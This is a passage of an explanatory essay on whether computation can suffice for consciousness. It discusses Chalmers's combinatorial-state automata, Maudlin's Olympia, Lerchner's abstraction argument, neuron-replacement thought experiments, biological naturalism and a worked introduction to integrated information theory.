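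Inputs add some structure, but we can still group states to fit the computation we want. A system that keeps a record of everything it receives enters a different state for each possible history of inputs, and we can group those histories as we grouped the states of the clock. Under such a grouping, the program that only prints 0 counts as testing for primes if it has a record and a dial.

Chalmers's solution was to require separate parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, one for each part, and the table gives each part's next value based on the current values of all the parts. A physical system implements this automaton only if it has a distinct region for each part and would respond correctly to every combination of values, including those that never occur.

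With n parts that have two values each, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each must lead to the right next value in all n parts, which makes n × 2ⁿ conditions. An observer can still choose which physical part stands for which part of the automaton, in n! ways, and which value of each part to call 1, in 2ⁿ ways. The last column gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one labelling makes the system fit a given automaton, assuming that the physical parts also have only two states each and that every combination leads to another at random.

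| Parts | Conditions | Possible labellings | Chance that one of them works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | at most 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | at most 1 in 32 |
| 3 | 24 | 48 | about 1 in 350,000 at most |
| 10 | 10,240 | about 3.7 billion | less than 1 in 10³⁰⁷² |

With one part, clever labelling can achieve a lot. With ten, it achieves almost nothing, and a brain has billions of nerve cells.

Someone could try to cheat by using physical parts with many more states, so that each one keeps a record of what all the others have done. Chalmers calculated that with three parts, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as at the start. No real system could keep such records. Chalmers thought that such a system shouldn't count even if it were possible, but admitted that he had no exact rule to exclude it. He also wondered whether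 requiring a separate region for each part was too strict, because ordinary computers move stored values from one place to another.

Searle's wall almost certainly fails these conditions, but a system that meets them for one computation may also meet them for others. For example, a gate with two inputs and three voltage levels can meet every condition for both AND and OR. Suppose its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we count low and middle as 0 and high as 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. If we count low as 0 and both middle and high as 1, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when either input is.

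Shagrir argues in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that if one system can implement several automata at once, this undermines the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two sufficiently sophisticated programs might have two minds. That is easier to accept when the programs use different parts of the computer than when the same voltages serve both computations, as with the gate. With shared voltages, it would be hard to say what separates one subject from the other.

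### Maudlin's idle machinery

Chalmers's reply to Putnam relies heavily on things that never happen. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop answered that, over a limited period, every open physical system at least implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, the series of states the automaton actually goes through. If the trace were enough for experience, the rock would still be a problem. Tim Maudlin had already argued that computational theories face a problem whether or not the trace is enough.

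His idea works on a small scale with the music box that plays the parity detector's answers to 1, 0, 1, 1 whatever the input. Suppose we attach a sensor to each of the four inputs. Each sensor controls a real parity detector that is switched off but already set to the state it would have reached by that point. If the fourth input is 0 instead of 1, the fourth sensor stops the music box and starts its detector in S1, which correctly outputs "Even". A fifth detector takes over if the input continues beyond four digits. The whole machine now gives the right answer to any input, so by Chalmers's first test it detects parity. Yet on the original input, the five detectors do nothing and the music box plays as before.

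*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) applies this trick to a program that, according to some computational theory, produces a toothache when run on a certain input.

1. A machine called Klara runs the program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty.
2. Maudlin notes which troughs Klara visits during the painful run and lines them up in that order. If Klara visits the same one twice, he adds a second trough and joins the two with a pipe.
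3. A second machine, Olympia, begins as an arm that travels once along the row, filling and emptying troughs as Klara did. The arm pays no attention to what is in them, so it replays the run without computing anything of interest.
4. At each trough, Maudlin adds a float on a chain. The chain leads to a copy of Klara, set to the matching stage of the run, with a block of wood jamming its gears. If the trough isn't as expected, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over from the arm.
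5. Olympia would now respond correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it runs the program. But when it starts with the original contents, no float moves, and every copy of Klara stays frozen.

The trouble comes from three claims that a computational theorist would like to accept:

- Running the right program on the right input is enough for a toothache.
- A system that performs only a trivial computation can't have one.
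- What a system feels during a period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period.

The first claim implies that the complete Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm on its own doesn't. But the same activity takes place in both cases, so the third claim implies that either both have a toothache or neither does. Maudlin thought that the first two claims were essential to a computational theory, and that rejecting the third would have serious drawbacks.

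He imagined the chains slowly rusting while Olympia repeats the run. One day they become so weak that they would snap if a float pulled them. No float ever does, but from that day Olympia no longer runs the program, so the toothache should vanish. Similarly, two recordings of a person's brain might show exactly the same neural firing, but between the recordings the person might have lost a connection that carried no signal in either. A computational theorist would have to allow that the person was conscious only the first time.

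Maudlin allowed that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might feel if its parts acted on one another as neurons do. He also allowed that the right computation might be necessary for experience, even if it isn't enough.

### Replies to Maudlin

One reply rejects the third claim. What a machine would do in other circumstances is a physical fact about it, and experience might depend on such facts as well as on what actually happens. Maudlin compared the machine to a pinball table. If you remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons. A ball launched differently would now go elsewhere, but it is hard to see how the missing pins could make a difference to this one. The reply also implies that a connection in the brain could affect what a person feels now even while it is inactive.

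*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues against the Olympia example that in a real computation, the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. Olympia's arm would move along the row in the same way whatever the first trough contained, until a float stopped it. On this view, Olympia isn't computing during the painful run, with or without the chains, so the rust makes no difference. This is a good answer to Olympia, but it doesn't deal with the brain, because the neurons that fire there do respond to their inputs, and the idle connection still affects what the brain would do with other inputs.

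*Conscious Computations* suggests that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the computation that actually happens. If so, experience could belong to the actual computation, and the idle parts might not matter. But it is hard to specify that computation without mentioning the rest of the table. The parity detector and the music box produce the same outputs on 1, 0, 1, 1, and we distinguished them by what they would have done with other inputs. A theorist could also accept that the arm alone has a toothache, but then a replay is enough for experience, and because Bishop's traces are everywhere, experience would be everywhere too.

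Maudlin's argument is weaker against choice than against experience. The lawnmower's recharging counts as a choice partly because it would have kept mowing if its battery had been stronger, so parts that are idle at the time may well matter to whether it is choosing. But a toothache seems to be fully present while it lasts. Maudlin thought this difference made it easier to treat intelligence as a matter of dispositions, though he still found the result strange. On that view, a version of Olympia that solves a problem does so intelligently when its idle parts work and stupidly when they are jammed, even though it does exactly the same thing both times.

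### Who divides up the voltages?

Gualtiero Piccinini tries to find computation in the mechanism itself. On his account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to rules that depend on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. In a common type of logic chip, an input from 0 to 0.8 volts counts as low and one from 2 to 5 volts counts as high. Engineers chose those limits, and calling low 0 and high 1 is only a convention. But the next gate responds the same way to 0.1 volts and 0.6 volts, whether or not anyone is watching. A rock has no mechanism with this function, so it doesn't compute.

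Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that this account hides the onlooker without removing them. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but, as PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) points out, he isn't presenting the company's view. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. At the scale of chips and nerve cells, physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously.
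2. A computation needs a finite alphabet of symbols.
3. Physical processes can make a system settle into stable states, but they can't turn a range of voltages into a symbol. Someone has to assign the symbols.
4. Assigning symbols requires concepts, and concepts come from experience. Whoever does it, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker, must therefore already have experiences.
5. Computation therefore presupposes experience and can't be what produces it.

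To support the third step, Lerchner describes a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock market prices, and nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. If the argument works, no program, however complex, could make a machine feel. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might have experiences, but only because of its physical constitution.

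The device shows that voltages have no meaning of their own, but not that it takes a person to sort them. A listener can call the series of voltages a melody or a list of prices, but renaming it doesn't change the voltage at which a gate switches. Lerchner answers that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, which vanishes from the computation only because a mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as the same, but the next gate also responds to both in the same way.

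The fourth step is more doubtful. Some programs sort data into groups of similar items without help, and Lerchner denies that these groups are concepts, because no experience anchors them. But a computational functionalist thinks the right kind of sorting might itself amount to experience, so Lerchner is assuming part of what he needs to prove. He also says that a living organism's metabolism divides its surroundings into discrete states directly, without choosing to, so he needs to explain why a circuit can't do the same.

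Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner on different grounds. They argue that even if computations belong to mechanisms, someone still has to decide which states to distinguish, where the system's boundary lies and how to match the system to a computation, and that the physical facts don't settle these decisions. This objection doesn't depend on what symbols mean or where concepts come from. The gate with three levels already suggests that the objection has some force.

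### Labels, boundaries and grain

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply to Lerchner by separating three decisions that a scientist makes when describing a system.

| Decision | Example | What constrains it |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the states | calling a high voltage "1", or a series of voltages "a melody" | nothing in the system |
| What to include, what to measure and what to change | studying one brain area, recording firing rates, stimulating cells with magnetic pulses | whether the predicted effects occur |
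| How finely to divide the states | two voltage levels or three | the system's own responses, once the second decision has been made |

They agree with Searle and Lerchner that names are arbitrary and that experience can't depend on them. They deny that the other two decisions are arbitrary in the same way.

The gate shows how a system's responses can settle the third decision. One proposed rule, from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, is to choose the description with the most *effective information*. To measure this, we set the inputs to every combination equally often and ask how much the results tell us about what we did. For a gate that always responds in the same way, the answer in bits is

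EI = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

where p is the share of the trials that give each output. With three levels there are nine combinations. One gives high, one gives low and seven give middle, which comes to 0.99 bits. With the AND grouping there are four combinations, and one of them gives 1, which comes to 0.81 bits. The OR grouping also scores 0.81. The rule therefore selects the description with three levels, whatever anyone calls them. Integrated information theory has a different rule for choosing how finely to divide a system.

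Ma and Kanai then set two conditions that any computation must meet if experience is to depend on it. First, it must not depend on how we label the system's states. A logic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if we call high 1, but OR if we call high 0. "Computing AND" therefore fails this condition, but the pattern of responses that both names describe passes. Second, the system must have several variables that affect one another, and this organisation must show in how the system responds when one of them is changed. A metal strip that bends as it warms responds reliably, but it fails because it has only one variable. A recording also fails, because changing one moment in it has no effect on the next.

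They apply these conditions to a Hopfield network, a simple network that settles into stored patterns. A small one might have five nodes, each on or off. The nodes take turns updating, and each adopts the majority value of the other four or keeps its own value if there is a tie. If all five are on and someone switches off one or two, the network switches them back on. If someone switches off three, the other two switch off too, and the network settles there. Renaming the nodes doesn't change any of this, and each node affects the rest, so the network meets both conditions.

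A lookup table that lists the final pattern for each of the 32 possible starting patterns could give the same results as the network. But the table has no nodes that correct one another, and changing one line makes only that line wrong, so Ma and Kanai conclude that it fails the second condition.

The transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, is less clear-cut. Its internal activity is brief, and what lasts from one step to the next is mostly the stored text of the conversation or the network's fixed weights. Ma and Kanai say that a standard chatbot which starts afresh each session fails the second condition across sessions, because none of its variables sustain one another over that time. They don't say that it fails within a single conversation. Even the verdict across sessions depends on what we count as part of the system. If the chatbot keeps notes from earlier sessions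 and we include them, more of the system persists.

Ma and Kanai present the two conditions as a minimum. They don't think the Hopfield network is a plausible candidate for experience, since it has no model of itself and doesn't make information available to a wider system. The network doesn't choose between actions either, so neither condition ties experience to choice. Maudlin's problem also remains. Rust on Olympia's chains changes how the machine would respond if someone altered a trough. The rust could therefore change whether the machine meets the second condition, even though nobody alters a trough.

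### Is choosing what to change another kind of labelling?

Before testing how a system responds, a scientist must decide which changes to try. Ma and Kanai expect Lerchner to object that this choice already imposes an alphabet of permitted changes. They reply that, unlike a label, a choice of changes can be wrong about a system, because it leads to predictions that may fail. For example, a theory that treats two brain areas as a unit is wrong about the brain if stimulating one never affects the other.

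This is a good reply to the claim that all such choices are arbitrary, but two choices can both pass the test and still imply different computations. Suppose one experimenter sets the inputs of the three-level gate only to middle or high. The AND grouping scores 0.81 bits and the OR grouping scores 0, so the experimenter reports an AND gate. A second experimenter uses only low and middle, gets the opposite scores, and reports an OR gate. Each experimenter's predictions about their own trials all come true.

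A third experimenter who tries all three levels can show that each of the others found only part of what the gate does. Testing a wider range of changes can therefore correct the result from a narrower one, which would make no sense if the choice were only a matter of naming. But an experimenter could always widen the range further, for example by adjusting the voltages by hundredths of a volt or heating the gate, and nothing about the gate determines where to stop. Ma and Kanai concede that they have no rule, based on the system alone, for choosing its boundary or the changes to try. They leave this to theories of consciousness and the evidence for them.

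For a gate, this hardly matters, because several descriptions can be true at once. It matters more if one accurate description of a patient's brain contains the computation for pain and another doesn't. A functionalist could say that one such description is enough for pain, and accept that a brain may contain more subjects than the patient knows about. Or they could add a rule that picks out a single description, as Hoel's does once someone has fixed the range of changes. The proposed ingredient would then be the computation plus the rule, and the rule would need its own evidence.

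## Checking whether the material matters

Suppose someone finds a rule for determining which computation a brain carries out during a toothache. An engineer could then carry out the same computation in silicon, and if computational functionalism is true, the silicon would have the toothache too. The natural test is to change only the material, but the experimenter would have to rely on what the subject said, and a subject running the same computation would say the same things whether or not it felt the toothache. Philosophers have therefore mostly used thought experiments.

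### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends his principle of organizational invariance, according to which two systems have the same experiences if they share a functional organisation in enough detail to determine everything they would do. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, which a combinatorial-state automaton can describe. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences.

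He begins by supposing that he is wrong. Imagine a silicon copy of you, called Robot, that has your organisation but feels nothing. A surgeon could turn you into Robot in small steps:

1. She replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals by sending out the same ones.
2. She replaces the neuron next to it. The two chips now exchange digital signals, with no chemistry between them.
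3. She carries on until no neurons are left. Your organisation never changes, so you behave throughout as you would have done anyway.

You start out at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow, and by the end you feel nothing. If your experience stopped all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none, and the surgeon could turn your experience on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because no known fundamental law has jumps of this kind.

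The alternative is that your experience fades. Joe, a person partway through this change, sees pale pink and has only a slight twinge in his head. He still exclaims at the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache. He believes what he says, at least if beliefs depend on how a brain is organised.

The argument depends on the premise that a rational, conscious being whose mind works properly can't be so wrong about its own experience. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, while Joe's is as good as yours. He concludes that Joe's experience has probably not faded, and that Robot feels what you feel.

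In Searle's version of the operation, the patient correctly believes they have gone blind. They want to cry out, but hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain corresponds to this new belief or to the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing exactly what the neurons they replaced did.

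### A switch between two circuits

Even if Robot feels something, it might see blue where you see red. Joe's case doesn't rule this out, since someone whose colours had shifted could still be right about how bright and varied they were. Chalmers's second argument deals with this possibility.

The surgeon divides the operation into ten stages. Red can't become blue in ten steps that are each too small to notice, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. She builds the chips for that stage, installs them beside the neurons they would replace, and adds a switch that puts either circuit in control. You look at an apple while she flips the switch back and forth. Your experience alternates between two colours, but both circuits send the same signals to the rest of your brain, so you don't flinch, frown or lose track of your conversation.

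The premise here is that you can notice a dramatic change in your experience if you are rational and paying attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to give up than the premise about Joe, because the change happens suddenly and before your eyes. He adds that the molecules in your brain are always changing in ways that don't affect its organisation. If such details could alter your experience, the colours you see might be changing now without your noticing.

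He admits that the argument can't exclude a difference in shade too slight to notice, or an effect of the circuit's speed, since a much slower circuit wouldn't work in your head. He also says that a real volunteer would report a constant red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the design guarantees that report, so, as with Hanson's zombies, it doesn't change the odds.

### Could you be that wrong?

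Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in introspection missing the change, since the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals. Psychologists have also shown that people can miss large changes in a scene, but usually in something they aren't attending to, whereas Chalmers's volunteer is staring at the apple.

Schwitzgebel's point about signals is more serious. Noticing is something the brain does, and the surgery doesn't change what the brain does. Anyone who thinks experience depends on the material should therefore expect the patient's experience to change unnoticed. Ned Block has similarly objected that the replacement argument begs the question, because if the material matters, replacing it would change the patient's experience.

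Chalmers can reply that conscious, rational beings are broadly right about their experiences in every case we know. But every case we know has a brain made of neurons, and the dispute is over what happens without them. Someone who doesn't trust Robot's claim to see red also needs a reason to trust Joe's, since the same organisation produces both claims. A strong illusionist would instead reject the premise because, on that view, all of us are about as wrong about our experiences as Joe is about his.

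Other critics doubt that the surgeon could make the chips. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives examples of how closely a neuron's signals depend on its chemistry. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a messenger, passes through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A chip would have to reproduce this firing without having any such chemicals to clear.

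Chalmers had anticipated this kind of objection. If no chip can do a neuron's job, then no silicon system shares your organisation, and his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can support the organisation that experience needs. Chalmers and Seth could then both be right. Someone who uses the replacement argument to claim that a particular machine has experience still has to show that the machine has the right organisation, in as much detail as the argument requires.

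### A nation and a room

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined the people of China doing the work of a brain. Each person has a radio and follows simple rules about when to signal to whom, and together they control an artificial body. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, so each of 1.4 billion people would have to stand in for about 70. If a person needed a second to do what one neuron does in a millisecond, and handled their 70 neurons one at a time, the nation would take about seven weeks to reproduce a minute of brain activity. A computational theory implies that stubbing the body's toe would still produce pain, and that the pain would not belong to any of the people.

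Block found this hard to believe, as most people do. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe that a mass of neurons could feel, and yet it does. Block's answer was that we know from our own case that brains support experience, however odd that seems, but have no such evidence about nations. This is a fair reason to be less sure that the nation feels, but it isn't evidence that the nation feels nothing. Chalmers also points out that the surgeon could replace your neurons with tiny people instead of chips, and the questions about Joe would be the same.

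Searle's Chinese room (1980) is about understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he matches the shapes to rules and copies out other shapes, and the people outside receive sensible answers. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

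The usual reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and Searle is only one of its parts. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. His critics say that a second mind might then be running in his head without his knowing.

To make this an argument about experience, we have to replace "he doesn't understand the answers" with "he doesn't feel the toothache that the program describes". This version is weaker. Searle can check whether he understands Chinese, but if the program had a toothache, we would have no reason to expect the person running it to feel it, just as we don't expect a single neuron to feel yours. Chalmers makes this point by having the tiny people in your head take over one another's jobs until one of them does everything and keeps written records. He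 would expect that system to have experiences, but he wouldn't expect the person running it to share them.

### What living things might add

The nation and room thought experiments make people doubt that organisation is enough, but they don't show what is missing. Seth suggests it is life. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

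Block's current view is less specific. In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), which he discussed on the Mindscape podcast, he separates a role from its realizer. Fragility is a role, since anything that breaks when struck is fragile. Its realizer in a wine glass is the way the molecules are bonded. Similarly, experience might depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, as well as on the computations themselves. Whether it does matters for animals as well as machines, because a worm shares more of our biology than a chatbot does, even though the chatbot may share more of our computations.

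Several biological properties could be what matters, and it is worth asking whether a machine could have each of them.

**Metabolism** is the chemistry by which an organism turns food into energy and into its own tissue. A program can calculate these reactions but can't carry them out. A robot with a fuel cell already does something like the first half, turning fuel into energy, but it doesn't build itself out of the fuel. Its designers also normally keep the power supply from affecting the computation.

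**Self-maintenance** comes in weaker and stronger forms. Seth accepts that a robot could have real needs for energy and repair, whereas the needs of Solms's agent exist only in a simulated world. The stronger form is autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself. Seth knows of no human-designed system that fully qualifies, since synthetic biologists have modified existing cells but haven't yet built new ones from scratch. But he doesn't require living things to be made of carbon, so a machine that produced itself might count as alive.

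**Continuous time** is easier to engineer. In a standard computation only the order of the steps matters, so a program paused for an hour between two steps would still perform the same computation. If the program felt pain, it is hard to say whether the pain would last through the pause. A brain can't stop in this way, and the exact timing of its signals affects what happens next. Voltages in analogue circuits also vary continuously, so a machine could have this property even if no digital program does.

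In **electrochemical signalling**, neurons use moving ions to carry a signal along a cell and, usually, chemicals to pass it to the next. An engineer could in principle build a device that used ions and the same chemicals. A theorist who thinks experience depends on this kind of signalling has to explain why the ions and chemicals matter. If they matter because of the pattern of effects they produce, the ingredient is still organisation, described in finer detail. If they matter in themselves, the theorist needs a reason to pick these chemicals over others.

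None of the four could be the whole ingredient, because none is present exactly when experience is. The liver metabolises, for example, and so does a brain in dreamless sleep or under anaesthetic. Seth accepts this and leaves open what separates conscious living things from other living things. He therefore doesn't name a simplest conscious system, although he suggests that the most basic experience might be a formless feeling of being alive. A creature with only that feeling might not need to choose, because a body can regulate itself without comparing options, as ours does when it sweats.

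Seth's positive case is that being alive helps to explain what experience is like. Like Solms, he thinks that moods and emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well the brain is keeping the body within safe limits. This may explain the character of our feelings, but it doesn't show that only living things feel, since the self-regulating lawnmower has to stay within safe limits too. Seth also observes that every known conscious system is alive, but they are all made of carbon too, and he doesn't think carbon is essential. He says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

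### Brain waves that calculate

A 2026 proposal makes it harder to contrast computation with material. Orenstein (2026), in *Cognition and consciousness arise from analog computations, says new theory*, describes a review in The Journal of Neuroscience by Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy of MIT. They argue that the brain computes with travelling waves of electrical activity, and that consciousness arises when these waves bring the whole cortex into an organised state.

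The arithmetic comes from the way waves add up where they meet. If two waves have heights A and B, and have reached points θ and φ in their cycles, the combined level is

A cos θ + B cos φ

When two waves with heights of 3 and 2 overlap, two crests add up to 5, two troughs add up to −5, and a crest of the first on a trough of the second gives 1. Closer to Truth's *Miller’s Brain Waves’ Analog Organization of Cortex* explains that the two waves can represent any value between −5 and 5, whereas a digital circuit must round to one of a fixed set.

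Miller and his colleagues think that slower waves, called alpha and beta, carry goals and act as moving stencils that determine where and when faster gamma waves can bring in information from the senses. This lets the brain regroup millions of neurons in a fraction of a second, much faster than it could rewire the connections between them.

Their main evidence about consciousness comes from anaesthesia. Three drugs that act on different molecules disrupt the waves in similar ways as people or animals lose consciousness. Miller, Brincat and Roy conclude that consciousness depends less on particular receptors or types of cell than on large-scale wave organisation. But anaesthetics stop subjects from deciding and responding as well as from feeling, so these results can't show which of these capacities the waves support. Miller told the Picower Institute, where he works, that his group still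 has to look for direct signs of analogue computation in the waves. AZoLifeSciences' *Salk Neuroscientists Discover Computational Power of Traveling Brain Waves* (2026) reports a separate review that also proposes a role for waves in processing information, which is to help the brain infer what is causing its sensations.

The simplest system that adds waves is a pond with two ripples, which chooses nothing and presumably feels nothing. Miller excludes the pond by requiring waves large enough to unify a cortex, and he thinks much of what the waves do is unconscious. He then needs to explain what unifying a cortex involves and whether anything else could be unified in the same way.

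Even if the theory is right, it is unclear whether to call the ingredient a computation or a physical process. A laptop can calculate A cos θ + B cos φ, but no waves combine inside it. A network of electronic oscillators would contain real waves but no living cells. Functionalists who care only about the answer would accept both machines as having the ingredient, those who care about the waves would accept only the oscillators, and Seth would probably accept neither.

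Computation in silicon can depend on its material too. Seth describes experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used simulated evolution to configure chips. Some of the circuits depended on how far their components were from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Copies of those circuits on another chip might not have worked. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal", because it dies with its hardware. If brains compute this way, experience could be a computation that no ordinary computer can run.

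### The calculator and the storm

People who doubt that a computer could feel often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A storm requires actual wind and water, but adding only requires turning inputs into the right outputs, so a simulated calculator really does add.

| Thing simulated | What makes something a case of it | Is the simulation a case of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 7 and 5 | getting from the two numbers to 12 | Yes |
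| A game of chess | making legal moves in turn | Yes |
| A storm | moving air and water | No |
| Digestion | breaking down actual food | No |

Digestion also shows that a process can need the right material without needing a living thing. Acid and enzymes in a glass vessel can break down food.

To place experience in the table, we would need to know what makes something an experience, which is what we are trying to find out. The storm comparison therefore shows only that simulating something doesn't always produce it. It can't show that a simulated brain feels nothing. Some defenders of simulated minds reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person, but as Seth points out, this assumes that a simulated person can feel.

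Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to say what a simulation would need. They separate four relations that one system can have to another:

- It *simulates* the other if an observer can read its states as standing for the other's states, as forecasters do with a climate model.
- It *implements* a computation if, as Chalmers required, its states would change correctly for every input.
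- It *intrinsically realises* the computation if, in addition, those states are real divisions in the system, which affect how it behaves, and not groupings that an observer has chosen.
- It *duplicates* the other if it also has the relevant physical make-up.

They think that intrinsic realisation is what matters for experience, if experience is computational at all.

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma had defined a system's states purely by what it would go on to do. States x and y count as the same if

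b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible sequence of inputs w

where b_x(w) is the output the system would give after w if it started in x. Take the parity detector that stores every digit. After three inputs it holds one of eight records, four with an even number of 1s and four with an odd number. All the even records lead to the same future answers, and so do all the odd ones, so the eight records collapse into two states. By this definition, the machine is the same as the detector that only ever had two states.

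Kanai and Ma now think the definition is too coarse for experience, because it treats a giant lookup table as equivalent to a brain that gives the same responses. They therefore add to the definition what would happen if someone changed the system's internal state. In the detector that stores its digits, an experimenter could change the first, second or third digit separately. The other detector has no stored digits to change, so the two now count as different.

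They conclude that if experience depends only on this kind of internal causal organisation, then anything that has the organisation has the experience, even if its makers call it a simulation. They don't claim that any present computer has this organisation, but they argue that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to say what relevant structure it lacks. That is a reasonable demand, but people who believe the simulation is conscious also have to show that the organisation is enough for experience.

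It is also hard to tell whether an ordinary computer simulating a brain would meet their condition. Suppose its memory holds a number for the voltage of each neuron. If someone changes one of these numbers, the others later change much as the voltages in a real brain would, which suggests that the computer has the brain's causal organisation. But the memory cells don't act on each other directly. A single processor reads one neuron's number, does some arithmetic and writes another's, repeating this for every pair of neurons in turn. So the answer depends on whether we look for the causal organisation in how the numbers change or in how the hardware parts act on each other.

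## Measuring how a system acts on itself: integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, whether a computer has experience depends on its hardware. Its physical parts must act on one another in the right way, whatever the numbers in its memory stand for. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the first version of the theory in 2004 and has revised it several times with colleagues. It is the most exact proposal so far for an ingredient that isn't a computation. It is also among the most controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

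### From experience to physical requirements

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, begin with experience, whereas most theorists begin with the brain and try to explain how it produces experience. They list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and ask what a physical system would need to match each one.

| Every experience is | For example | So the system must |
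|---|---|---|
| intrinsic | your view of a room exists for you | have effects on itself |
| specific | it is this view and no other | be in a state that picks out one cause and one effect within the system |
| unitary | you see the left and right sides together | do more as a whole than its separate parts account for |
| definite | your view stops short of the back of your head | consist of one exact set of units, no more and no fewer |
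| structured | you see a hand resting on a book | contain groups of units whose causes and effects overlap |

To describe a system in these terms, we list its units and, for each possible current state, give the probability of each possible next state. Mass, charge and chemistry matter only by affecting these probabilities.

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes definiteness as the only one of the five properties that isn't obvious from introspection. Getting from the first column to the third is harder. A novel can describe one unified scene in thousands of separate letters, so it isn't clear that a unified experience needs a unified system. Tononi and Boly propose, rather than deduce, that an experience is identical to a pattern of cause and effect, and they want people to judge this proposal by how well it explains human experience.

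### Calculating φs

The quantity φs ("phi-s") measures how far a system's effects on itself exceed what its separate parts account for. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, studies rings in which each unit copies its neighbour, sometimes incorrectly. For example, suppose a ring has three units, all of them on, and each copies correctly with a probability of 0.75.

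1. The probability that all three will be on at the next step is 0.75³, or about 0.422.
2. Now cut two of the three connections and replace their signals with coin tosses. The probability falls to 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.188.
3. The cut costs the system p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability before the cut and q the probability after it. This comes to 0.422 × log₂(0.422/0.188), or about 0.49.
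4. Repeat the calculation for the past, asking how strongly the present state points to one particular earlier state. The smaller of the two results counts. In this ring they are equal, so φs is 0.49.

There are many ways to cut a system, and the theory uses the weakest point, which is the cut with the smallest loss per possible connection. To find it, the theory divides the loss from each cut by the number of connections the cut would sever if every unit were wired to every other. Without this division, the smallest loss would usually come from cutting off a single unit. Cutting the input to one unit causes a loss of 0.25 over two possible connections, or about 0.12 each. The cut in step 2 causes a loss of 0.49 over five, or about 0.10 each, so it is the weakest point even though its total loss is higher.

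Tanabe compares the ring with a network in which two units copy each other and the third copies itself. If all three units are on, each possible next state has the same probability as in the ring. But we can separate the third unit from the other two without cutting any connections, so φs for the three together is 0.

### One subject at a time

In the theory, every possible set of units has a φs value. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest φs is a subject, and the others, larger or smaller, have no experience. In Tanabe's ring, the three units together form one subject, because no smaller group can both affect itself and be affected by itself. In the other network, the pair has a φs of 0.66 and the third unit about 0.4, so under the theory they are two separate subjects.

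This defines exactly where one subject ends and another begins, which temperature couldn't do. In a human brain, Tononi and Boly expect the subject to lie mainly towards the back and centre of the cortex, where neurons form a dense lattice. They think the rest of the body probably divides into trillions of tiny entities, which they call "ontological dust". These entities bring the theory close to panpsychism.

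The rule also means that a system can stop being a subject because of something outside it. If an engineer connected Tanabe's pair to other units and the larger set scored higher, the pair would no longer have an experience of its own. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that this conflicts with the claim that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that the claim rules out dependence on an observer's point of view but allows dependence on surrounding matter.

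### From φs to Φ

A second quantity, Φ (capital phi), describes the subject that has won. Within it, a *distinction* is a group of units with a cause and an effect that the group's own parts can't account for. A *relation* is an overlap among the causes or effects of distinctions. Each has its own score, and Φ is the total:

Φ = Σ φ(distinctions) + Σ φ(relations)

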